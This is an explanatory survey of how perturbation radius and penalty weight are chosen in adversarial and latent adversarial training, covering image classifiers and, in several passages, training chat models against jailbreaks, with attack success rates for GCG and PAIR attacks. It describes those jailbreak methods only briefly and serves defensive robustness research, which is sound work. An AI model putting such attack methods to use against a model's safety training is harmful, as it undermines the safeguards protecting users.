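# Choosing the perturbation radius and penalty weight in adversarial and latent-perturbation training

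## Which numbers have to be chosen in robust training?

Robust training methods train a neural network to behave well even when someone tampers with its input. The problem is best known from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier mislabel an image. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, generates such examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Language models have a related weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training and can make it produce text it was trained to refuse. In 2024, several groups adapted adversarial training to chat models by altering the numbers a model computes from the words rather than the words themselves.

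Adversarial and latent-perturbation training both require two numbers that are chosen in advance rather than learned. The perturbation radius (ε) sets how large a perturbation the training should guard against, and the penalty weight (λ) sets how much that protection counts relative to ordinary performance. Papers use conflicting symbols for both, and their recipes contain other numbers that look similar but have different functions.

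### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, δ the change, and L the loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the network fixed and finds the change of size at most ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the update, which holds that change fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. Training repeats both steps on every batch of data. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient taken at the worst-case change is a valid direction for improving the whole objective. Real networks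 do not meet that condition, and no practical attack is sure to find the exact worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. If the loss ends up small for every δ of size at most ε, no permitted attack can succeed, but this guarantee does not cover larger changes.

A radius is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale lets the adversary shift every pixel value by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 radius lets the adversary make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so shifting each by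 0.031 (8/255, on a 0–1 scale) gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the radius and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where η is the step size and Π brings any point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. (Despite the name, the search climbs the loss.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so the search can reach the edge and keep moving along it.

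Clean accuracy is measured on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy on inputs changed by a stated attack at a stated radius. In the 2017 experiments, a wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. At ε = 8, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, because a stronger attack may lower it.

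For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that make the model misbehave, and it depends just as much on the attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained the small chat model Phi-3-mini to resist harmful requests. The ASR of GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, fell from 25% to 5%. The ASR of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, stayed at 40%.

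### One loss, several methods

Most of these methods minimise some version of "clean loss + λ × worst-case loss within ε":

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\delta)\Big]$$

The methods differ in what they use for the clean term and the λ-weighted term, and in where they apply the perturbation δ. Plain adversarial training has no clean term. This amounts to letting λ grow without limit, because multiplying a whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum. The user can then trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy only by changing ε.

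Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, kept the clean loss and changed the robust one. They start from the fact that a classifier's robust error equals its ordinary error plus its boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, uses the ordinary loss for the first part. For the second, it uses the largest divergence between the network's predictions on x and x + δ, for any δ within ε, which doesn't depend on the true label. The notation is easy to misread because TRADES divides the robust term by λ, so the penalty weight is 1/λ, which was set to 1 or 6 in the main experiments. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the same weight as β and uses λ for the balance between the original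 labelled data and extra examples labelled by a standard model.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) had earlier proposed a method, VAT, with almost the same form. VAT adds a divergence between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, with a weight α and an ℓ2 radius ε. This term needs no labels, so VAT can learn from unlabelled data, and its main purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in every experiment and tuned only ε, since the two play similar roles when the radius is small.

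Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, applies the change to token embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts each piece of text. ε limits the change to each token separately. The attack is targeted, meaning the change is chosen to make one particular harmful reply as likely as possible. The training loss has a "toward" term (weight 0.5) that raises the probability of a refusal under attack, an "away" term (weight 0.5) that lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and a utility term (weight 1) on ordinary conversations with no attack. If the utility term is treated as the clean loss, λ is 0.5 and multiplies the sum of the other two terms.

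Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change deeper in the network, in the hidden activations that one layer passes to the next. The hope, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) puts it, is to uncover weaknesses without needing inputs that trigger them. Its published versions fill the slots differently:

- Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the plain min-max objective on one hidden layer, with no clean term.
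- Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at specific harmful replies and perturbed four layers at once, each under its own limit. They added the attacked loss to a loss on benign data without any coefficient, which makes λ equal to 1 by default.
- He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, wrote LAT for classifiers exactly as in the general loss above, with an explicit weight.

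| Method | Where the change acts | Radius | Paper's weight, translated to λ | Other choices that define the problem | Numbers that only serve the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Input | ε | None (no clean term, so λ → ∞) | Norm | Step size, number of steps |
| TRADES | Input | ε | 1/λ in the original paper, β elsewhere | Norm | Step size, number of steps, size of the random start |
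| VAT | Input | ε | α, fixed at 1 | Norm | Power iterations K, probe size ξ |
| CAT | Token embeddings | ε per token, relative to average embedding size | Toward and away weights of 0.5 against a utility weight of 1, so λ = 0.5 | Norm, loss cutoffs, share of utility data | Step size, number of steps |
| LAT, untargeted | One hidden layer | ε | None (no clean term, so λ → ∞) | Norm, layer | Step size, number of steps |
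| LAT, targeted | Four hidden layers | ε for each layer | None written, so λ = 1 | Norm, layers, form of the benign loss | Step size, number of steps |
| LAT, weighted | Hidden layer | ε | λ_adv | Norm, layer, token positions | Step size, number of steps |

The most confusing symbol is α, because its meaning varies between papers. It is the penalty weight in VAT and the attack's step size in the papers on PGD and CAT, and with a subscript it is also a loss weight in CAT. Equal values of λ may not mean equal strength either. Sheshadri and colleagues used two benign losses, one that rewards the reference reply to a harmless prompt and one that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. These losses are on different scales, so a weight of 1 strikes a different balance against each.

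### Numbers that define the problem and numbers that help to solve it

The radius, norm, weight and layer define the problem that training solves, so they would matter even if the attack always found the exact worst case. The step size and number of steps would not matter in that case, and neither would K and ξ, which control how VAT approximates the most damaging direction.

With real attacks the distinction is less clear. If the number of steps times the step size is less than the ℓ∞ radius, an attack that starts from the clean input never reaches the edge, so the effective radius is smaller than the nominal one. A crude search can also ruin the training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step attacks at a large radius, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that such attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. Past a certain point, though, more search helps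 little. Miyato and colleagues found one power iteration enough, and Mądry and colleagues found that the losses from 100,000 random restarts of PGD clustered tightly. It seems right to make these search settings adequate and then leave them fixed, rather than tune them to trade clean accuracy against robustness. It is tempting to use fewer steps because He and colleagues estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in LAT.

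### Two meanings of "penalty"

The word "penalty" causes a separate confusion. The penalty weight λ multiplies the robustness term in the loss that the model minimises. A different construction drops the fixed radius and charges the adversary for the size of its change:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)-\gamma\,c(\delta)$$

where c(δ) measures size and γ is the perturbation price. The two numbers push in opposite directions. Raising λ shifts training towards robustness. Raising γ makes large changes expensive, so the adversary makes smaller ones and training shifts back towards clean performance. The price takes the place of ε, and a loss can contain both γ and λ.

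Using a penalty instead of a fixed radius also changes how large the perturbation is for each input. Suppose that the loss is linear near x, with gradient g, and that the penalty is γ‖δ‖₂². The adversary's best perturbation then has length ‖g‖₂/(2γ), so inputs where the loss is steeper receive larger perturbations. Under a fixed ℓ2 radius ε, the best perturbation has length ε for every input.

### Why validation accuracy cannot settle the choice

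People usually set a training option by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. Miyato and colleagues did this for VAT on MNIST with 10,000 validation images, and it suited them because they wanted ordinary accuracy. The method fails when the aim is robustness, because models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ in robustness. In experiments by He and colleagues on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B classifier and one trained with CAT both scored 98% on clean reviews, but the GCG attack succeeded 97% of the time against the first and 8% of the time against the second.

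Where robustness conflicts with clean accuracy, clean accuracy is a misleading guide to choosing the radius. A larger radius usually lowers it, so a user who selects on clean accuracy will tend towards the smallest radius available, and eventually towards no robust training at all. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the conflict is total. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and alternate the correct label from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an adversary with radius ε can fool it on every one. A classifier that always predicts the same label is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much clean accuracy matters, which the data can't provide.

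Robust accuracy is the natural replacement, but it requires choosing a test radius as well as a training radius. The training radius limits the changes made to the data during training. The test radius limits the changes made during evaluation, and it should reflect what a real attacker could plausibly do. For a given network, accuracy under the worst permitted change equals clean accuracy at radius zero and cannot rise as the test radius grows, because the larger region contains the smaller one. Testing each candidate at its own training radius would therefore favour small radii again. A fair comparison holds the test radius fixed and varies the training radius. Robust accuracies measured at different radii are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues report about 96% on MNIST both at a radius of 0.1 and, with a larger network, at 0.3, and the second result is much stronger. Training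 at one radius also does not protect a network far beyond that radius. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 did as well or better at smaller test radii, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

When a language model is trained on perturbed embeddings or activations, the training radius has no counterpart in the real threat, because someone attacking a chat model through its prompt types text and has no access to the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues state that an attacker with latent-space access is not the threat they consider, and they list as a limitation of latent adversarial training (LAT) that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. The radius is therefore only a training setting. The practical way to judge a value is to train with it, then attack the finished model with text and check its ordinary performance.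 Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by sweeping over candidate values.

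## How large should the perturbation radius be when inputs are perturbed?

When training perturbs the input itself, the radius corresponds to the size of a real attack, because an attacker can alter a photograph in the same way that training does. How to choose ε depends on the aim. If the network has to withstand an attack, the threat determines the test radius, which might, for instance, have to cover every change that a person would not notice. If the aim is better accuracy on ordinary inputs, as with VAT, ε is a regularisation strength and can be tuned on validation data.

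Researchers who train robust image classifiers usually use the same radius as earlier papers. This keeps their results comparable, but it doesn't show whether that radius suits any particular threat.

### Where the conventional values come from

The two best-known radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, reached most later work through Mądry and colleagues. They wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, and chose the ℓ∞ ball because others had recently studied it as a natural choice. They left richer notions of similarity to future research. Their argument supports the shape of the set more than its size, and they used the two radii as experimental settings without deriving them.

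The MNIST radius of 0.3 is about 77 levels on the 0–255 scale, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 radius, and a change that large is easy to see. MNIST can tolerate it because most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white. After a shift of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so a network that thresholds each pixel at 0.5 still recovers the digit. Colour photographs have no such gap between their pixel values. "Similar" can therefore only mean on MNIST that a person would still read the same digit, while on CIFAR-10 it is closer to meaning that a person would hardly notice the change.

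8/255 has since become the standard radius for CIFAR-10 through repetition. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *LAS-AT*, observe that most work evaluates robustness with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 at radius 8/255, and they train competing methods at 8/255 because the original papers did. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, use the same radius to compare more than twenty fast training methods. The usual values are smaller for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained at 2/255 and 4/255 to compare their method with an earlier one. Doubling the radius lowered clean accuracy from 60.9% to 55.5%. Robust accuracy was 43.4% at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, each measured at the radius used in training.

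ℓ2 radii need an adjustment for image size. If an adversary moves each of d pixel values by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 radius that allows the same average change per pixel value must therefore grow with the square root of the dimension:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\varepsilon_{\text{old}}\sqrt{d_{\text{new}}/d_{\text{old}}}$$

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, roughly followed this rule. They started from a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which they call relatively standard. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the rule multiplies the radius by 7, giving 3.5. They used 3.5 for a nine-class subset of ImageNet, 3 for the full set, and 5 for small collections such as horses and zebras. The rule would give 5 only for images of about 320 × 320 pixels.

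The scaling preserves the average change per pixel, but not necessarily the difficulty of the problem or the visibility of the change. Under this rule an ℓ∞ radius would need no adjustment, so 8/255 would carry over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, yet the customary ImageNet values are two to four times smaller. The customary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii also correspond on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.0, which matches the ℓ2 radius of Santurkar and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.7, more than three times their radius of 0.5.

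Santurkar and colleagues also report that the exact value of ε mattered little. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results as one trained at 0.5. However, they judged the radius by the quality of pictures, because they trained robust networks in order to generate, repair and edit pictures using the networks' gradients. Two networks can produce equally good pictures and still differ in clean or robust accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues did no grid search, for lack of computing power, and they suggest finding a more direct way to set ε as future work, for example from a desired level of robust accuracy.

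### Training at one radius and testing at another

Once the threat model has set the test radius, the obvious default is to train at the same radius. A larger training radius might leave a safety margin, since robustness on the training images carries over only partly to new images, but it would reduce clean accuracy.

Jia and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using ordinary PGD training at several radii, then attacked each copy at several radii. Compared with training at 8, the intended attack radius, training at 15 gave lower accuracy against attacks at every radius below 8, slightly higher accuracy at 8, and clearly higher accuracy above 8. The network trained at 15 had a clean accuracy of only 76.7%, far below that of the networks trained at 8 or less.

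Even the slight gain disappeared when Jia and colleagues used a stronger training method, AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. They tested the result at radius 8 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Raising the training radius from 8 to 15 cut clean accuracy from 80.7% to 66.7% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.4% to 47.0%. Accuracy against ten-step PGD also fell, from 55.3% to 52.2%, so the choice of attack doesn't explain the difference from the first experiment. Keeping the radius at 8 and taking 15 search steps instead of 10 left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

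These results come from one dataset and one architecture, with no measure of spread across repeated runs, and 15 is far above 8. They provide little evidence about a small margin, such as training at 9 for a test at 8. They do suggest that a large margin is a poor tradeoff unless the real attack may well exceed the specified radius. In that case, it is probably better to raise the test radius too, so that the evaluation measures the benefit of the extra protection.

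### When the perturbed input no longer fits its label

Adversarial training assumes that no perturbation within the radius changes the correct label. When the radius is large enough, this assumption is false, and training penalises the network for correct answers.

Perfect robustness is possible only if the radius ε is less than half the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes. If two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it can't be robust at both images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an adversary with ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier can only guess.

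Mądry and colleagues use this fact to question an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The earlier work tested only with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step and can miss changes as simple as painting the image grey. When accuracy at a large radius is impossibly high, the attack used in the test is probably weak.

Labels can become doubtful at radii well below the one that reaches the grey image. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and it kept fairly good accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 4.5. But when they looked at the altered digits, they judged that even a person could be confused. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains changes with a larger ℓ2 length, up to 8.4, but none of them can change a pixel by more than 0.3. An ℓ2 attack of size 4.5 can turn about 20 pixels completely from black to white, enough to add or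 remove part of a stroke. Whether a change alters the label depends on where in the image it falls, which the radius alone doesn't show. Looking at a sample of worst-case images at the proposed radius takes little effort, and it seems necessary when the radius comes from a formula or another dataset.

Even when the labels remain correct, a radius that works for a large network may be too large for a small one. Correctly classifying every point in a ball around each image requires a more complicated decision boundary than classifying the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every input, even though they could learn to classify accurately from unperturbed images.

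### Catastrophic overfitting

The second failure at large radii comes from the search. PGD with many steps is expensive, and a popular shortcut trains on FGSM examples instead:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The single-step attack uses a perturbation δ that moves every pixel value by the full radius, in the direction that raises the loss at x. If the loss is linear within the ball, δ is exactly the worst change. Training on this attack works well up to some radius. Beyond that radius, training can proceed normally for many epochs (passes through the data) before the network loses all robustness to multi-step attacks, even though it still resists the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

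*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also reports the cosine between the gradient of the loss at each image and the gradient at a random point in the surrounding ball. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, which means that the loss was no longer even roughly linear inside the ball. Training had made the loss low at the point FGSM reaches without making it low elsewhere.

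The radii at which this happens depend on how the single step is taken. Wong and colleagues start from a random point in the ball, take one step of size η, and clip the result to the ball. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robustness rose with the step size up to η = 10/255, where it reached 46.1%, and steps larger than 11/255 gave 0%. Starting from the clean image with a step of 8/255 also gave 0%. Seven-step PGD training with the same kind of shortened schedule reached 50.7% and took five to six times as long.

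| Data | Single-step attack used in training | Robustness survives | Robustness collapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean start, η = ε | ε up to 6/255 | ε = 8/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| CIFAR-10 | Random start, η = 1.25ε | ε up to 9/255 | ε = 10/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Random start, η varied | η up to 10/255, the best value | η above 11/255 | Wong and colleagues |
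| ImageNet | Clean start, η = ε | ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 | Not observed | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| ImageNet | Random start, η = 1.25ε | ε = 2/255 and 4/255 | ε = 6/255, after 3 epochs | Wong and colleagues; Andriushchenko and Flammarion |

The random start hurts on ImageNet at 6/255, although it helps on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, all the methods they compared performed about equally well up to 4/255, but their performance differed at larger radii. Two-step PGD, which searches a little more than FGSM, also collapsed, but at larger radii.

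Why does a random start help? Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives the network more varied examples, including some from the interior of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training in which every perturbation had to end at a corner of the ball, with each pixel value moved by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so examples from the interior aren't needed when the search takes several steps. Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For step sizes up to 2ε, they bound its expected ℓ2 length by

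$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}-\tfrac{\eta^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

At η = 1.25ε this comes to 0.89ε√d, so at a radius of 8/255 the perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, stopped early, reached 45.4% at a test radius of 8/255, about the same as the random start (45.6%) and well above a full step of 8/255 (36.4%). For single-step training, going slightly below the test radius can therefore be better than matching it.

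However, perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. Training with a random start worked at ε = 9/255 and plain FGSM failed at 8/255, yet by the same formula their perturbations are equally long.

If robust accuracy suddenly drops to zero at 10/255 in single-step training, the search for adversarial perturbations has failed, which doesn't show that the radius is too large for the task. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD training still reached 30.7%, while random-start FGSM reached 22.2% even when stopped before its collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proposed keeping the single step and penalizing disagreement between the gradients at nearby points. This prevented collapse in their tests up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

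In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) study what besides the radius triggers the collapse. They observe that it is typical of ℓ∞ training and rare in ℓ2 training, and link it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, since an ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the full amount however small its gradient is. Their remedy adjusts the norm during training, using ℓp norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. However, perturbation size may explain part of the difference between norms. Their stable ℓ2 run used a radius of 32/255, about 0.13, while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7, about fourteen times longer. Lowering p at a fixed radius also shortens the longest permitted perturbation, so size could also explain their finding that low values of p prevent collapse, though they also reduce robustness somewhat.

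Other recent work suggests that collapse happens because the attack varies too little. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other sizes, forwards and backwards along the usual direction. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 forwards and at 6/255 backwards, yet stayed high at 6/255 forwards and at 2/255 backwards. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to handle particular step sizes instead of the whole ball. Their method draws a random step for each pixel value and adjusts the upper limit according to how linear the loss currently is. They report that it consistently avoided collapse across datasets and architectures with one fixed group of settings. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise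 attributes collapse to the restricted directions of single-step attacks. This is compatible with the corner experiment, because PGD that must end at a corner can still reach many different corners, while FGSM reaches only the one determined by the first gradient.

The collapse is also hard to notice during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights at short intervals. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, mostly within 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by about 70% or more. Because the loss hardly changes in that direction, training has almost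 no tendency to reverse the collapse.

To counter collapse, Pan checks PGD accuracy on validation images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this reset to a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without it. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and AutoAttack accuracy was 50.5%. However, the reset triggered in only one of them, so the evidence for it rests largely on that run, and Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts along with the weights.

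The thresholds in the table also depend on the training schedule. Wong and colleagues found a random start reliable at 8/255 over 30 epochs. Pan and Yao trained for 100 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images. Their AutoAttack accuracy averaged 43.1% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which they interpreted as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. The best single-step methods in their comparison were much more stable. One of these, LIET, reached 50.0%, compared with 50.5% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights, and took little more than a third of the time.

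A sufficiently strong PGD attack detects most collapses. In Pan's run, a network that ten-step PGD defeated had 86% robust accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255, which cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 ball from a clean start. Even stronger PGD misses some failures. ELLE, a method in Pan and Yao's comparison that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 47.2% against 50-step PGD but 32.5% against AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures. A radius chosen with single-step training therefore needs several seeds and a final test with an attack stronger than the one used to select the checkpoint.

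## Should the radius change during training or differ between examples?

Researchers have varied the radius during training because a network may learn to withstand perturbations that it cannot withstand at the start. They have also varied it between images because some lie much closer to another class than others do. They did so partly to improve accuracy and partly in the hope of having one fewer number to tune. The radii below are ℓ∞ values on the 0–255 scale, so 8 means 8/255.

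### Raising the radius from zero

An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses margins to explain why a large radius can hurt early in training. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point within a radius ε of the image. If ε is smaller than the margin, that point is on the correct side of the boundary, and lowering the loss there raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the worst point is beyond the boundary, and an update can lower the loss there while the boundary stays where it is or moves closer to the image. Margins are near zero at the start of training, so a large fixed radius exceeds almost all of them.

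Ding and colleagues tested a gradual increase on CIFAR-10, growing the radius linearly from 0 over the first 50 epochs. With a fixed radius of 24, the network's clean accuracy was 10.9%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With a ramp up to 24, it reached 58.4% on clean images and 41.1% at a test radius of 8, but only 9.7% at a test radius of 24, which is again no better than guessing. The ramp allowed the network to train but did not make it robust at the target radius, so a successful run after a ramp is not evidence that the radius is sensible. With a target of 8, the ramp barely changed clean accuracy (85.1% to 85.6%) or robust accuracy (46.5% to 46.2%).

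The ramp matters much more in certified training, which replaces the attack with a bound on the worst case. One of the simplest versions is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues made work on larger networks in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Each pixel starts as an interval of half-width ε around its true value. A linear layer with weights W turns half-widths r into |W|r, and a ReLU sets the negative part of each interval to zero. The last layer yields an interval for every class score. The certified loss uses the lower end of the correct class's interval and the upper end of every other class's, so it is never smaller than the true worst-case loss.

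Gowal and colleagues minimise κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss, which corresponds to a penalty weight of λ = (1 − κ)/κ. They start with ordinary training (ε = 0, κ = 1), then slowly raise the radius ε to its target and lower κ to 1/2, so λ rises from 0 to 1. They found that changing κ gradually helped and that raising ε gradually was necessary.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, trace this need to the width of the intervals in an untrained network. On average, each layer multiplies the width by

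$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

where n is the number of inputs to each unit and 𝔼|W| is the average size of a weight. Under a common default for the starting weights, this factor equals √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. The intervals soon become too wide to say anything useful about the class. A small ε keeps them narrow while the weights adjust. Shi and colleagues also found that training tends to switch units off. A unit whose interval lies entirely below zero always outputs zero and so adds no width, but a network with too many such units classifies badly. Shorter ramps make this worse.

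Certified training is sensitive to the speed of the ramp. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that raising ε 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues did stopped training on MNIST from converging, though an extra loss term restored convergence. The original ramp took 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, and one later method used 900 epochs of warm-up out of 2,000. Shi and colleagues cut the whole run to 160 epochs by choosing starting weights that make the width factor exactly 1, normalising every layer, and penalising wide intervals and inactive units during the ramp. At radius 8 on CIFAR-10, they could not prove robustness for 65.0% of test images, compared with 68.0% for Gowal and colleagues. They still used a ramp, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also raises both the radius and the loss coefficient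 from 0 in its experiments.

A schedule adds at least two settings, its length and shape, and often a starting radius or a separate ramp for λ. In certified training, the length has to be chosen carefully. For ordinary adversarial training at a radius of 8, the results of Ding and colleagues suggest that a linear ramp is optional.

### Giving each image its own radius

The argument for giving each image its own radius is that any single value is too large for some images, where a permitted change can alter the true label, and needlessly small for others. To compare the methods, suppose the network gives the correct class of a clear image a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, and fooling it takes a change of 14 levels, while for an ambiguous image the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, and a change of 3 levels is enough.

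Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, measure whether PGD succeeds against each image. Training starts with a warm-up of 5 or 10 epochs at radius 8. After that, the algorithm attacks image i at a slightly larger radius, εᵢ + Δ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, εᵢ + Δ becomes the candidate radius. Otherwise the algorithm attacks at εᵢ and keeps that value if the network resists, or proposes εᵢ − Δ if it does not. The new radius is a weighted average:

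$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow (1-b)\,\varepsilon_i + b\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{candidate}}$$

With Δ = 1.9 and b = 0.1, a radius changes by at most 0.19 per epoch. After one epoch, the clear image's radius would rise from 8 to 8.19 and the ambiguous image's would fall from 8 to 7.81. If the boundary did not move, the clear image's radius would settle near 12 after 22 epochs and the ambiguous image's just under 3 after 27. In practice the boundary moves throughout training, and the average radius on CIFAR-10 ended at around 11.

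On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy against 1,000-step PGD from 42.4% to 41.2%. A smaller fixed radius would also trade robustness for clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained comparison networks at every fixed radius from 1 to 8. Their method did better than the resulting tradeoff curve. The tradeoff was less favourable on ImageNet, where they compared the method with training at a fixed radius of 16 and tested with targeted attacks. Clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 51.0% to 62.7%, but accuracy at a test radius of 16 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%.

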